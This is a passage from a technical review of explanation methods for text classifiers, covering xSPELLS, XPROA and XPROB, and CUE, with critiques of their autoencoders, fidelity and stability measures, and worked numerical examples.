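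The formula favours variety. A candidate with five new neighbours is worth adding as long as it is less than five times as far away as the nearest one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the candidates are all at roughly the same distance, so the distance penalty hardly distinguishes between them and the choice depends almost entirely on coverage.

### The datasets and the classifiers

The journal article covers five tasks, each with two labels.

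| Dataset | Texts | Task | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5,593 | hate speech or neutral tweet | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Polarity | 10,660 | negative or positive film review | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| YouTube | 1,778 | spam or genuine comment | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Liar | 12,788 | false or true political statement | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Question | 5,891 | question about an entity or another kind | 0.85 | 0.84 |

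The texts average about 9 words in the question dataset and 18 to 22 in the others. Lampridis and colleagues trained the black boxes on 75% of each dataset and used the rest for the autoencoders and explanations. They computed their scores on about 100 texts per dataset.

Both black boxes are designs from before 2023, and neither uses a pretrained language model such as BERT. One is a random forest of 100 decision trees, and the other is a small recurrent network trained from scratch. Some of the trained classifiers are weak. An accuracy of about 0.6 on a two-way task leaves little to explain, and on the hate dataset, always answering "neutral" would be right 74% of the time.

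The random forest is also a poor test of the main argument for using a VAE. Its input is a list of TF-IDF weights, which reflect how often each word occurs and are higher for rare words. These weights don't record word order, so the forest can't distinguish a grammatical sentence from the same words scrambled, and the broken grammar that LIME produces by deleting words doesn't affect its predictions. Fluent variations should matter more for the recurrent network, and more still for a classifier built on BERT, which Lampridis and colleagues did not test.

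### Three autoencoders

The quality of the sentences depends on the VAE, and the journal article describes three. Lampridis and colleagues compare them by reconstruction error, the average cosine distance between the TF-IDF weights of a text and those of its reconstruction. An error of 0 means the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and an error of 1 means they have no words in common.

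The first was a small recurrent VAE trained on texts separate from the ones to be explained. It was trained on only 1,049 tweets from the hate dataset and 1,998 reviews from the polarity dataset, whereas SocRat's VAE was trained on 10 million sentences. Its reconstruction error was 0.95 on both datasets, and its KL term was so small that Lampridis and colleagues diagnosed KL vanishing (posterior collapse). KL annealing didn't help enough, and they dropped this VAE from the experiments. An xSPELLS user with a thousand or so texts therefore can't expect to train a usable generator from scratch.

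They then trained the same kind of VAE on the whole test set, including the texts it would help to explain, and called this the best case. The error fell to between 0.26 and 0.59, depending on the dataset. Lampridis and colleagues say that this is realistic for developers who debug a classifier on a fixed, representative set of texts. That seems fair, but the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new text from a user. The VAE could also have memorised much of its training set, since for the YouTube comments it had 500 latent dimensions and only 400 training texts. If it did, some of the "generated" sentences are close copies of real comments, and a simple search for similar comments might have found them without a VAE.

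The third was the pretrained VAE Optimus. Lampridis and colleagues used the version with 768 latent dimensions and a KL weight of β = 0.5, which emphasizes accurate reconstruction more than a full VAE does. They fine-tuned it for ten epochs on texts separate from those to be explained. This is the fairest of the three tests, but the reconstruction error was between 0.76 and 0.95. On the hate and polarity datasets it was 0.95, no better than with the small VAE they had dropped.

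Lampridis and colleagues argue that Optimus preserves a text's meaning while changing its words, which would raise this error without making the sentences less useful. Some samples fit that description, such as "check out my black dubstep video" for the comment "Check out this video on youtube". Others are unrelated to the original text. For "What is money made of", one exemplar is a question about the third largest city in America, and for a review that begins "You can practically hear george orwell turning over", one is "a charmer from belgium". A measure of similarity in meaning would have separated good paraphrases from unrelated sentences, which word overlap can't do.

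The conference results probably also belong with the best case. The conference paper describes a VAE trained on separate texts and reports errors of 0.26 on the hate dataset and 0.59 on the polarity dataset. The journal article reports an error of 0.95 for a VAE trained on separate texts, and errors of 0.26 and 0.58 for the VAE that had seen the texts. The close match suggests that the conference paper's VAE had seen them too, although neither publication states this.

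The Optimus experiments are also the hardest to repeat. *X-SPELLS-V2* (Lampridis, State and colleagues) comes with code for the two small VAEs, but using Optimus requires adapting Optimus's own scripts.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of the neighbourhood for which the surrogate model gives the same label as the black box. In the journal article, xSPELLS scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on every dataset, with both black boxes and both autoencoders. LIME scores between 0.21 and 0.71. This result is much weaker than it seems from the scores, though it looks like the strongest one for xSPELLS.

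Lampridis and colleagues measure the tree's fidelity on the same set of about 200 latent vectors that they fitted it to. They used the default settings of the scikit-learn library, which keep splitting a tree until every leaf contains a single label. Such a tree reproduces the labels of its training points perfectly, even if those labels are random. The fidelity should therefore be exactly 1.00, so some detail of the calculation must differ from the published description. LIME's linear surrogate has too few weights to memorise its neighbourhood like this.

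The fidelity scores also barely depend on which autoencoder is used. On the hate dataset, the reconstruction error rises from 0.26 with the best-case VAE to 0.95 with Optimus, while fidelity falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. A tree can fit the labels of 200 sentences equally well whether or not those sentences are related to the text.

LIME's scores have problems of their own. The two publications report very different values for the same datasets and the same types of black box:

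| Dataset and black box | LIME, conference paper | LIME, journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, random forest | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Hate, neural network | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Polarity, random forest | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Polarity, neural network | 0.91 | 0.21 |

Lampridis and colleagues don't explain the change. Seven of the ten values in the journal article are below 0.5. If fidelity meant agreement on labels, a score of 0.21 with two labels would mean that LIME's model disagreed with the black box 79% of the time, and reversing its answers would raise the score to 0.79. The values more likely measure something else. LIME's software reports R², the share of the variation in the black box's probabilities that the linear model accounts for, which can easily be that low even when the model usually gets the label right.

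A better experiment would draw a fresh set of latent vectors around each text, decode them, and check how often the tree predicts the black box's label. It would also report the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. This baseline matters most for Optimus, where Lampridis and colleagues switched off the balancing step. If 97% of a neighbourhood has the same label, a surrogate that always predicts that label has a fidelity of 0.97 without using the latent vector.

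### Usefulness, stability and diversity

Lampridis and colleagues measured usefulness with a simple program in place of a human reader. The program receives some exemplars and counter-exemplars, finds the one whose words are most similar to the original text, and predicts that the black box gave the text the same label. As a baseline, they gave the program random training texts instead, with an equal number for each label. xSPELLS did better, especially when the program saw only one or two sentences of each kind, and the two autoencoders performed about equally well. The article plots these results as curves without giving numerical values.

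The baseline is too easy to beat because its sentences are unrelated to the text, while xSPELLS picks sentences that are close to it. The nearest real texts with each label would make a much better comparison, and they wouldn't need to be generated. The experiment doesn't show that the VAE's sentences are better than those texts, or that people find them helpful. Both publications call for a study with human readers.

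The stability measure, which Lampridis and colleagues call coherence, asks whether the explanation changes in proportion to the text. For each text *x*, they take its nearest text *c* and its tenth-nearest text *f* and calculate

coherence = [D(f, x) / d(f, x)] / [D(c, x) / d(c, x)]

where *d* is the distance between two texts and *D* is the distance between the lists of ten words in their explanations. The ideal value is 1. In the journal article, the averages range from 1.09 to 1.33 for xSPELLS and from 1.05 to 1.17 for LIME. LIME's advantage is small but statistically significant in most cases. Lampridis and colleagues expected this, because LIME can only choose words from the text itself, and similar texts share words. In the conference paper the two methods had been about equal.

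A value near 1 doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. If an explainer returned completely unrelated words for every text, *D* would always be 1, its maximum. With distances to *c* and *f* of 0.8 and 0.9, the coherence would then be 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, which is about as close to 1 as many of the published averages. The measure also doesn't test whether xSPELLS returns the same explanation when run twice on one text, which is a concern because the method starts from random draws.

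To test diversity, Lampridis and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with taking the five nearest counter-exemplars. The greedy algorithm achieved higher h(S) on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant. But h(S) is the quantity the algorithm maximises, so the result mainly confirms that it works as designed. They also report that usefulness and stability were comparable under the two selection rules.

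The tests of diversity and usefulness did not include LIME, although the journal article's abstract lists both among the ways xSPELLS outperforms LIME. The only numerical comparisons with LIME are on fidelity, where the scores aren't comparable, and stability, where LIME did slightly better.

### What the sentences tell a user

An example from Lampridis and colleagues shows how hard it can be to read an explanation of this kind. The exemplars are "stupid brown fox" and "stupid red dog", and the counter-exemplars are "lovely brown cat" and "cute red cat". A black box that labelled everything without a cat as hate speech would produce the same four sentences as one that relied on the word "stupid", though the second reading is more natural. The user can rule out the colours, since "brown" and "red" occur on both sides. To decide between the adjective and the animal, the user needs the black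 box's label for "stupid brown cat", which isn't among the sentences.

This is the problem of words that change together, which also affected SocRat, but here the reader has to solve it without a regression. Real output is messier than the example because the sentences often differ in nearly every word. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) points out that searching in a latent space, as xSPELLS does, doesn't guarantee that only a few input features will change.

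The decision tree doesn't resolve this either. It may separate the two labels by dimension 310, but nobody knows whether that dimension represents insults, animals or sentence length. *XPROAX* (2021) argues that a surrogate model built on latent features is reasonable only after sufficient study of what those features represent. Lampridis and colleagues would like to translate the tree's rules into rules about text, which they describe as a challenging task for future work.

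The sentences may also make the classifier look more sensible than it is. One review in the conference paper describes a film as "eminently forgettable", and the random forest correctly labels the review as negative. xSPELLS returned exemplars with words such as "trash", "imperfect" and "unfunny". LIME gave by far the largest weight, −0.30, to the word "off", which occurs in the phrase "stave off doldrums". Lampridis and colleagues count this in favour of xSPELLS because LIME missed the words that carry the meaning. However, the forest's accuracy on these reviews is only 67%, and it may have relied on "off". In that case, LIME revealed a fault in the classifier that the plausible sentences from xSPELLS obscured. Deleting "off" from the review and rerunning the forest would help settle the question.

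LIME estimates how much each word of this review contributed to the label, while xSPELLS shows what other texts with the same label look like. The words "trash", "imperfect" and "unfunny" don't appear in the review, so they can't be the reason for its label, but they may help show how the classifier treats reviews in general.

Lampridis and colleagues also ran Anchor, which looks for a few words that are enough to fix the label. It replaces the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech and checks whether the label stays the same. For "Check out this video on youtube", Anchor found that the random forest labelled a variation as spam whenever it contained both "out" and "youtube". LIME gave the most weight to "check" and "out". xSPELLS with the best-case VAE returned requests to subscribe to a channel. These show more of what the forest treats as spam, but Anchor's rule is a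 definite, testable claim about this comment. They compared Anchor's output with that of xSPELLS only by inspection, and found that Anchor's variations stayed very close to the original and, for the film review they tried, made no sense.

The same comment reveals a problem with the reconstruction baseline. With Optimus, the exemplars for the random forest include "best song for dancing", and the counter-exemplars include "hey everyone check out my new song at youtube". Lampridis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the forest misclassifying the comment. They report no such error with the best-case VAE. But the forest receives the original comment directly, so the label it assigns can't depend on the choice of autoencoder. Either they trained a different forest for each autoencoder, or the label belongs to the reconstruction and not to the comment.

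The second possibility would be serious, because the explanation would then be about a text the user never submitted. Such a mix-up is easy because the algorithm sorts the neighbourhood by comparing each sentence's label with the label of the reconstruction, but selects the exemplars by comparing their labels with the label of the original. The two procedures agree only if encoding and decoding leave the label unchanged. With a reconstruction error of 0.95, that needs checking, and Lampridis and colleagues don't report how often the label stays the same.

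### Later comparisons

*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), a paper on a rival method, shows xSPELLS's output for the Amazon review "i love this story", which a random forest had labelled as positive. The exemplars include "i love something" and "i am looking to love the garden to a beautiful story", and the counter-exemplars include "just terrible music and" and "i love this book so this is not that i was looking". The word lists help somewhat, since "love" is the most frequent word in the exemplars and isn't among the top three in the counter-exemplars, while "story" is near the top of both lists. The sentences are hardly more natural than the fragments LIME produces. That may partly reflect how well the rival group trained the autoencoder, and one review can't show how xSPELLS performs in general.

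In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object that xSPELLS and similar methods explain one black box with another, possibly a more complicated one, because generating text requires more knowledge than labelling it. Their alternative edits texts by explicit rules, and they report that it gives more stable explanations than methods that rely on a neural generator.

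The objection is partly right. If the counter-exemplars never mention the acting, for example, the user can't tell whether the classifier ignores acting or the VAE rarely writes about it. But an opaque generator is less of a problem in xSPELLS than an opaque surrogate would be, because the user can read every sentence and the classifier has labelled each one. The classifier gives "cute red cat" a different label regardless of how the sentence was generated. The VAE's opacity matters when someone generalises from the ten sentences to the classifier's behaviour on other texts.

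Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, compare methods that edit words directly with methods that work through a latent space. They conclude that latent-space methods can be overkill for tasks such as sentiment analysis and fake news detection. Lampridis and colleagues tested xSPELLS on five tasks, including these two, but the conclusion is about latent-space methods in general and isn't a measurement of xSPELLS.

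## Searching near the decision boundary, with and without a generator: XPROA and XPROB

xSPELLS takes its neighbours from random latent vectors, few of which lie close to the input. XPROA (local explainer with progressive neighbourhood approximation) looks for the decision boundary instead, which is where the classifier's label changes. It starts from real texts with the opposite label and moves from them towards the input, keeping the closest texts that still have the opposite label.

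Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi introduced the method in *XPROAX* in 2021. In a 2023 preprint, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, they and a fourth author shortened its name to XPROA and added XPROB, a version that edits real texts by explicit rules, without a neural generator. Cai and colleagues presented a revised XPROB at an IEEE conference in 2024.

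### Two requirements for a generator

Cai and colleagues require a generator to reconstruct its input and to place similar texts close together in latent space. If reconstruction fails, the neighbourhood forms around a different text. The texts must be close together because the search relies on nearby latent vectors decoding to similar texts. An autoencoder can meet one requirement but not the other, for example by reproducing every text perfectly while scattering near-identical sentences across the latent space.

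They rejected the VAE mainly because its KL term makes reconstruction less accurate. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) had reported an extreme case on restaurant reviews, where a standard VAE suffered posterior collapse and its reconstructions scored close to 0 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.

XPROA uses the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) proposed by Shen and colleagues as its generator. The encoder maps each text to a single point rather than a distribution. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these points from random draws from a Gaussian prior, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This pushes the points for all the texts, taken together, to fill the same region as the prior. Each text can still have its own point, so the decoder can reproduce it accurately.

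The adversarial part alone doesn't place similar texts near each other. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 strings of zeros and ones in five clusters of similar strings. An adversarial autoencoder reproduced every string but mixed up the clusters in its latent space. They also proved that, for a sufficiently powerful encoder, every one-to-one assignment of texts to points scores equally well on this training objective, so the encoder can ignore similarities between texts.

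Denoising removes that freedom. During training, the DAAE deletes random words from a text (30% of them in the main experiments), encodes the damaged copy and has to restore the original. "The food was great" and "the food was awful" can both become "the food was", and the decoder must then give both originals a high probability from the same latent vector. The decoder's probabilities change only gradually across latent space, so it does this best when similar sentences have nearby latent vectors.

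In the string test, denoising kept the clusters apart. On the restaurant reviews, Shen and colleagues took each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance and measured what share were also near it in latent space. Denoising raised this share by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Here, a text counts as "similar" if it shares most of its words with the original, whatever its sentiment. This suits XPROA because two reviews that differ only in "great" and "awful" tend to fall on opposite sides of a sentiment classifier's boundary.

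### The two-stage search

XPROA needs a corpus of real texts, which the black box labels. The experiments used 20,000 texts. For an input with latent vector *z*, the search works as follows.

1. From the corpus, XPROA takes the 20 texts nearest to *z* in latent space that have the opposite label. These are the first landmarks.
2. It draws two landmarks at random and interpolates between them.
3. The decoder turns each interpolated point into a text, and the black box labels it. XPROA drops the points whose texts have the input's label.
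4. From each remaining point, it interpolates towards *z*, decodes the results and adds them to a pool of candidates.
5. The closest candidate that still has the opposite label becomes a landmark for the next round. XPROA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has 20 new landmarks.
6. Further rounds follow until the landmarks stop getting closer or the search reaches its limit on rounds. The neighbourhood then consists of the nearest candidates with each label, up to 400 texts in total.

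Both stages use the same straight-line interpolation between a first vector z_p and a second vector z_q:

z(i) = z_p + i × (z_q − z_p) / (s + 1), with i going from 0 to s

Both *XPROAX* and the 2023 preprint give the difference as z_p − z_q, which points away from the second vector, so the form above corrects the sign.

In an invented two-dimensional latent space, the input lies at (2, 0), and two landmarks lie at (2, 4) and (−2, 4). With s = 3, each step from the first landmark towards the second is (−4, 0) / 4 = (−1, 0). Apart from i = 0, which returns the starting point, this gives (1, 4), (0, 4) and (−1, 4). If only the text at (1, 4) has the opposite label to the input, the search moves from there towards the input in steps of (1, −4) / 4 = (0.25, −1), passing through (1.25, 3), (1.5, 2) and (1.75, 1).

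If the label changes between the last two points, the text at (1.5, 2) becomes a new landmark. It is about 2.1 away from the input, while the old landmarks were 4.0 and 5.7 away. With the printed sign, the second stage would have moved from (1, 4) to (0.75, 5), which is further from the input. The published neighbours resemble their inputs, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

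The first stage adds variety by producing new texts between the landmarks, and the second stage narrows the search. With 20 landmarks and s = 10, one round can require the black box to label about 2,600 texts, so the search suits classifiers that take little compute to run.

### From the neighbourhood to an explanation

XPROA gives two kinds of explanation. The word-level one comes from a linear regression, much like LIME's, that predicts the black box's probability from the words in each neighbouring text. Unlike the decision tree in xSPELLS, the regression gives each word a weight.

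Because the neighbours contain new words, the regression also gives weights to words that don't occur in the input. Cai and colleagues call these words extrinsic and the input's own words intrinsic. With XPROA, they report "love" as the main intrinsic word for "i love this story" and "hate" as an extrinsic word with the opposite effect.

Extrinsic words can make a diagnosis more precise. In one example from *XPROAX*, a random forest labelled "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. Both LIME and XPROAX gave "worth" the most weight, which suggests the forest had missed the negation. XPROAX also returned the extrinsic word "not" with a negative effect. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the label, so the forest had evidently learned to use "not" as a negation but had not learned to use "n't" the same way.

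To test an extrinsic word, the method puts it wherever it fits best in the input. This can mislead when the new word replaces an existing one. Replacing "not" with "definitely" in "would not recommend" changed the label from negative to positive, and Cai and colleagues conclude that "definitely" plays an important role. But the edit also removed "not", which may account for the whole change. Running the classifier on "would recommend" would show whether removing "not" is enough to change the label.

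The sentence-level explanation lists five neighbours with the input's label and five with the opposite label. As in the journal version of xSPELLS, the selection favours sentences that are close to the input but differ from it in different ways.

These sentences exposed a fault that no one had planted. For "the desserts were very bland", which a neural network labelled as negative, XPROA returned "sausage" and "rooms" as extrinsic words, as well as the more obvious "good". The network also labelled the neighbour "the sausage were very good" as negative. Cai and colleagues found that each word appeared fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews. "Sausage" appeared more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "rooms" twice as often. The network labelled "the rooms were very good" as positive with a confidence of only 0.56, against 0.91 for the same sentence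 about desserts. The dessert review contains neither word, so they don't explain its label, but a developer would want to know about both.

### XPROB: editing real texts

Cai and colleagues designed XPROB to avoid explaining one black box with another, so it uses word counts instead of latent space. Its prototypes are the 80 corpus texts with the opposite label that are most similar to the input by TF-IDF weights. It puts the input's words into these prototypes one at a time, gradually making them more like the input. Each edited text joins the neighbourhood and serves as a prototype in the next round, until there are about 400 texts. The surrogate model and the two kinds of explanation are the same as in XPROA.

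For each word *w*, XPROB tries every position in a prototype. It can insert *w* between two words or replace a run of words with it, and it chooses the edit with the highest score:

score = P(w | preceding word) × P(w | following word) / eʳ

*r* is the number of words replaced, so the last factor discourages edits that replace much of the prototype. The probabilities are calculated from counts of corpus texts. P(w | preceding word) is the number of texts in which *w* directly follows that word, divided by the number that contain that word. The method can use *n* words on each side (*n*-grams), but the experiments use one word on each side.

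Suppose XPROB has to put "bland" into "the fries were good ." using these invented corpus counts. "Were" occurs in 1,000 texts and "were bland" in 12, which gives 0.012. A full stop occurs in 18,000 texts and "bland ." in 90, which gives 0.005. Replacing "good" therefore scores 0.012 × 0.005 / e, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Inserting "bland" before "good" replaces nothing, so its score is not divided by e, but "bland good" never occurs in the corpus. XPROB gives unseen pairs a small floor of 1/20,001 instead of zero, so the insertion scores about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing "good" scores higher, so XPROB produces "the fries were bland ."

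Anyone can look up the counts behind each edit. But one word of context on either side isn't enough to ensure good grammar, and XPROB also produced "desserts were the very bland".

### Comparison with other explainers

The 2023 experiments used Yelp restaurant reviews and the titles of Amazon product reviews. The texts averaged 8 to 9 words and were labeled positive or negative. The black boxes were a random forest of 400 trees and an eight-layer neural network with a recurrent layer. The random forest had an accuracy of 0.91 on Yelp and 0.77 on Amazon, and the neural network had 0.95 and 0.78.

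Cai and colleagues compared their two methods with LIME, xSPELLS and a version of ABELE that they adapted to text. ABELE, the image explainer that preceded xSPELLS, searches the latent space with a genetic algorithm. Every method that needed a generator used the same DAAE, trained on 200,000 unlabelled texts from the same source as the reviews. This isolates the effect of the search, but xSPELLS therefore did not run with its own VAE.

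The main measure is how far the classifier's confidence in the original label falls after changes to the words that an explanation identifies. The test masks words that support the label and adds words that oppose it, using only words with an absolute weight above 0.1. The average falls were as follows.

| Dataset and black box | LIME | xSPELLS | ABELE | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
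| Amazon, neural network | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

XPROA and XPROB are far ahead of the rest and close to each other. The same pattern held when Cai and colleagues used BERT as the black box in 2024. On Amazon titles, confidence fell by 0.58 with both XPROA and XPROB, and by 0.35 with LIME. On Yelp reviews, it fell by 0.77 with XPROA, 0.76 with the revised XPROB and 0.37 with LIME.

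The comparison with ABELE is the best evidence for XPROA's two-stage search, because the adapted ABELE differs from XPROA only in how it searches. ABELE's neighbourhoods tended to end up as copies of one sentence. For the dessert review, all five of ABELE's examples with the original label were the review itself.

The comparison with LIME is less fair. LIME uses only the words in the input, while XPROA and XPROB can add a word such as "terrible" to a positive review, which would lower most sentiment classifiers' confidence whatever the reason for the review's label. To check this, *XPROAX* included a baseline that deleted up to three random words and inserted a strong word of the opposite sentiment. The baseline lowered the confidence by 0.14 to 0.29, against 0.51 to 0.83 for XPROAX, so adding a strong word isn't enough to match XPROAX. A harder baseline would delete the word that LIME ranks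 first and insert the strong word. Without it, we can't tell how much of the advantage over LIME comes from better identifying which of the input's own words matter.

The threshold of 0.1 may also hurt LIME. For "horrible food", LIME gave neither word a weight above 0.04, although the network was almost certain that the phrase was negative. With weights that low, the test would edit no words and record no fall in confidence.

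A second measure, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), averages the fall from the original confidence after each edit, starting with the most important word. If the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and then to 0.25, the AOPC is the average of 0.40 and 0.70, or 0.55. Explanations score higher when they rank the most influential words first. XPROA had the highest or nearly the highest AOPC in every 2023 test. On Yelp with the neural network, however, LIME scored 0.59 and XPROB 0.57.

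The methods differ little in fidelity. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for LIME, XPROA and XPROB, and LIME had the highest value of the three on Amazon titles with the random forest. xSPELLS scored 1.000 in every test because its decision tree can memorise the neighbourhood. It did poorly on the other measures partly because they need weights for words, and xSPELLS gives only word frequencies.

The two methods differ most in stability. Cai and colleagues put 20 adjectives and 10 nouns into five short templates, such as "The ⟨noun⟩ is ⟨adjective⟩" and "A very ⟨adjective⟩ ⟨noun⟩". The network's output barely changed across the templates, so each word's weight should have stayed the same.

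| Method | Mean weight of adjectives | Standard deviation across templates | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| ABELE | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| XPROA | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| XPROB | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

XPROA was the least stable of the four methods, and XPROB the most stable by the overall similarity score. XPROA's instability contradicts *XPROAX*, which described the method as more stable than LIME based on a few hand-picked phrases. Cai and colleagues attribute the instability to the variety of XPROA's neighbourhoods, which bring different extrinsic words into the regression each time. ABELE's standard deviation was low partly because its weights were small.

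XPROB was also faster than XPROA, taking about one second per text compared with between 4 and 17 seconds. ABELE took between one and nearly three minutes, and LIME took about a tenth of a second or less.

XPROB's results weaken the original argument for generators, that fluent neighbours give better explanations than fragments. Its neighbours are often ungrammatical, yet it matched XPROA on most measures, even with BERT as the black box. Both methods start from real texts with the opposite label and bring in relevant new words, which probably matters more than fluency, at least for short reviews with two possible labels. Neither method has been tested on long documents. Cai and colleagues suggest splitting a long text into segments and editing each separately.

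### How far the explanation depends on the generator

In the most important experiment, Cai and colleagues changed only the generator. They ran XPROA on the neural network classifier for Amazon titles with four sizes of DAAE and four sizes of VAE. The VAEs differed from the DAAEs only in training. Reconstruction loss is lower when the generator reproduces its input better.

| Generator | Latent dimensions | Reconstruction loss | Fall in confidence |
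|---|---|---|---|
| DAAE | 32 | 11.8 | 0.46 |
| DAAE | 64 | 5.5 | 0.53 |
| DAAE | 96 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| DAAE | 128 | 3.9 | 0.57 |
| VAE | 32 | 25.2 | 0.33 |
| VAE | 64 | 25.7 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 96 | 27.0 | 0.30 |
| VAE | 128 | 27.8 | 0.33 |

With any of the VAEs, XPROA did slightly worse than LIME, which scored 0.34 on the same task. Changing the generator eliminated XPROA's advantage over deleting words.

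For example, when the input was "stay the hell away from this book", the largest DAAE generated neighbours such as "stay the hell away for this book" and "enjoy the movie away from this book". The largest VAE generated neighbours such as "where s roy with the rest?" and "why is so many of these songs?" The regression can't estimate the effect of "stay" or "hell" from texts like these, so the explanation missed several of the words that mattered.

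The VAEs in the test had probably collapsed, so this result isn't evidence against every VAE. Their reconstruction loss was high and did not improve with more latent dimensions, as expected if the decoder ignored the latent vector. If the losses are totals in nats for a title of about 8.5 words, the largest VAE gave the correct next word a typical probability of about 0.04, compared with 0.63 for the largest DAAE. Shen and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.15 in their own comparisons to avoid collapse, and a VAE trained that way would have made the test fairer.

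The four DAAEs give cleaner evidence, since none of them was broken. With the same classifier, cutting the latent dimensions from 128 to 32 lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.46. The score followed the reconstruction loss closely, which supports the first of the two requirements. Anyone who uses a generator to explain a classifier should therefore report how well it reconstructs the texts in question.

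Even a generator that reconstructs well can shape the explanation through the words it tends to write. XPROA found the fault with "sausage" only because its decoder happened to produce a sentence about sausages. If the decoder had never written the word, the explanation would still have looked complete. Ideally, an altered example should be probable under the true distribution of the data. Because that distribution is unknown, *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) explicitly replaces it in its mathematics with the one the generator has learned, and draws examples from that. Examples to which the generator wrongly assigns low probability will therefore rarely appear. The same applies to the language model that Mihaila and colleagues use to replace words.

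XPROB still partly has this problem, because it depends on its corpus. Its average fall in confidence was 0.54 with 2,000 texts, 0.59 with 5,000, and about 0.61 with 20,000 or more. The version that Cai and colleagues published in 2024 was somewhat more sensitive to corpus size, and its average fall rose from 0.48 with 2,000 texts to 0.58 with 20,000. In either version, a word that is missing from both the input and the prototypes can't appear in the explanation. But a user can search the corpus to see that the word is missing, and has no comparable way to look up what a neural generator is unlikely to write.

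These experiments measure how the quality of the explanations varies with the generator, but not how much their content changes. To measure the change in content, one could train several DAAEs of the same size from different random starting points and compare the words that XPROA ranks highest for each text. Any differences would come from the generators or from the random draws in the search. Repeating the search with a single generator would show how much the random draws contribute.

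## Perturbing a classifier's own text representation to locate its uncertainty: CUE

The systems described so far all give the classifier new sentences, so they need a generator that can write good ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced CUE (classifier uncertainty explanation), which changes the classifier's representation of the text instead of generating new text. It puts a small VAE between a language model such as BERT and the classification layer. The VAE replaces the language model's representation of the text with a similar one that makes the classifier less sure of its label, and CUE uses the difference between the two to look for the words causing the uncertainty.

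Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Optimus) wanted to avoid searching through altered texts, which takes a lot of computation. A 20-word sentence has about a million possible shortened versions, whereas CUE needs only one pass through a trained network.

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) earlier applied a similar idea to images and tabular data. It starts from an input that a classifier is unsure about and searches a VAE's latent space for a similar input that the classifier is sure about. If the two versions of a handwritten digit differ mainly in the lower half, that half probably made the original ambiguous. CUE instead moves towards greater uncertainty.

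### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. Two careful annotators may label the same comment differently, and more training examples wouldn't settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Li and colleagues define the two as parts of the classifier's average squared error:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[(y − E[y])²] + E[(E[y] − ŷ)²]

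Here y is the label a text receives, ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and E[y] is the average over the labels the text might receive. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a comment angry, and the classifier gives "angry" a probability of 0.9. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the epistemic uncertainty is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04.

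CUE defines epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the prediction and the truth, so calculating it requires E[y], which nobody knows for a real comment. Antorán and colleagues use the more usual definition, uncertainty about the model's weights, which one can estimate from how much different plausible weights disagree about an input.

To get around this, Li and colleagues rewrite the epistemic part as the total error minus the aleatoric part. They assume that training has minimised the total error, and infer that raising the aleatoric part will lower the epistemic part. They use the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ p log p, as a stand-in for the aleatoric part. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely.

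The inference doesn't hold, because the aleatoric part comes from the data and changes inside the classifier can't affect it. In the example, lowering the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the epistemic part from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because 0.8 is closer to 0.7. If the classifier had started at 0.7, lowering its prediction to 0.6 would have raised the epistemic part from 0 to 0.01. Higher entropy therefore reduces the epistemic part only if the classifier was overconfident.

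### The four-part loss

Li and colleagues first fine-tune the language model and the classification layer on labelled texts for 20 epochs. They then freeze both and train only the VAE, for up to 50 more epochs. The encoder maps the text representation *e* to 100 latent dimensions, with random noise added in the usual way. The decoder is a single matrix *W*, which turns the latent vector into a new text representation *e′*. The classifier's prediction is ŷ for *e* and ŷ′ for *e′*, and the loss is

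L = γ₁ ‖e′ − e‖² + γ₂ KL(ŷ′ ‖ ŷ) − γ₃ H(ŷ′) + γ₄ ‖I − WWᵀ‖

- The reconstruction term, ‖e′ − e‖², keeps the new representation close to the original.
- The agreement term, KL(ŷ′ ‖ ŷ), penalises a new prediction that departs from the original one, so the label should stay the same.
- The entropy term has a minus sign, so training rewards predictions that are less certain.
- The orthogonality term pushes the decoder's 100 directions to be perpendicular to one another and of length one.

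The constants γ₁ to γ₄ set the weight of each term. Li and colleagues leave them out of their list of hyperparameters.

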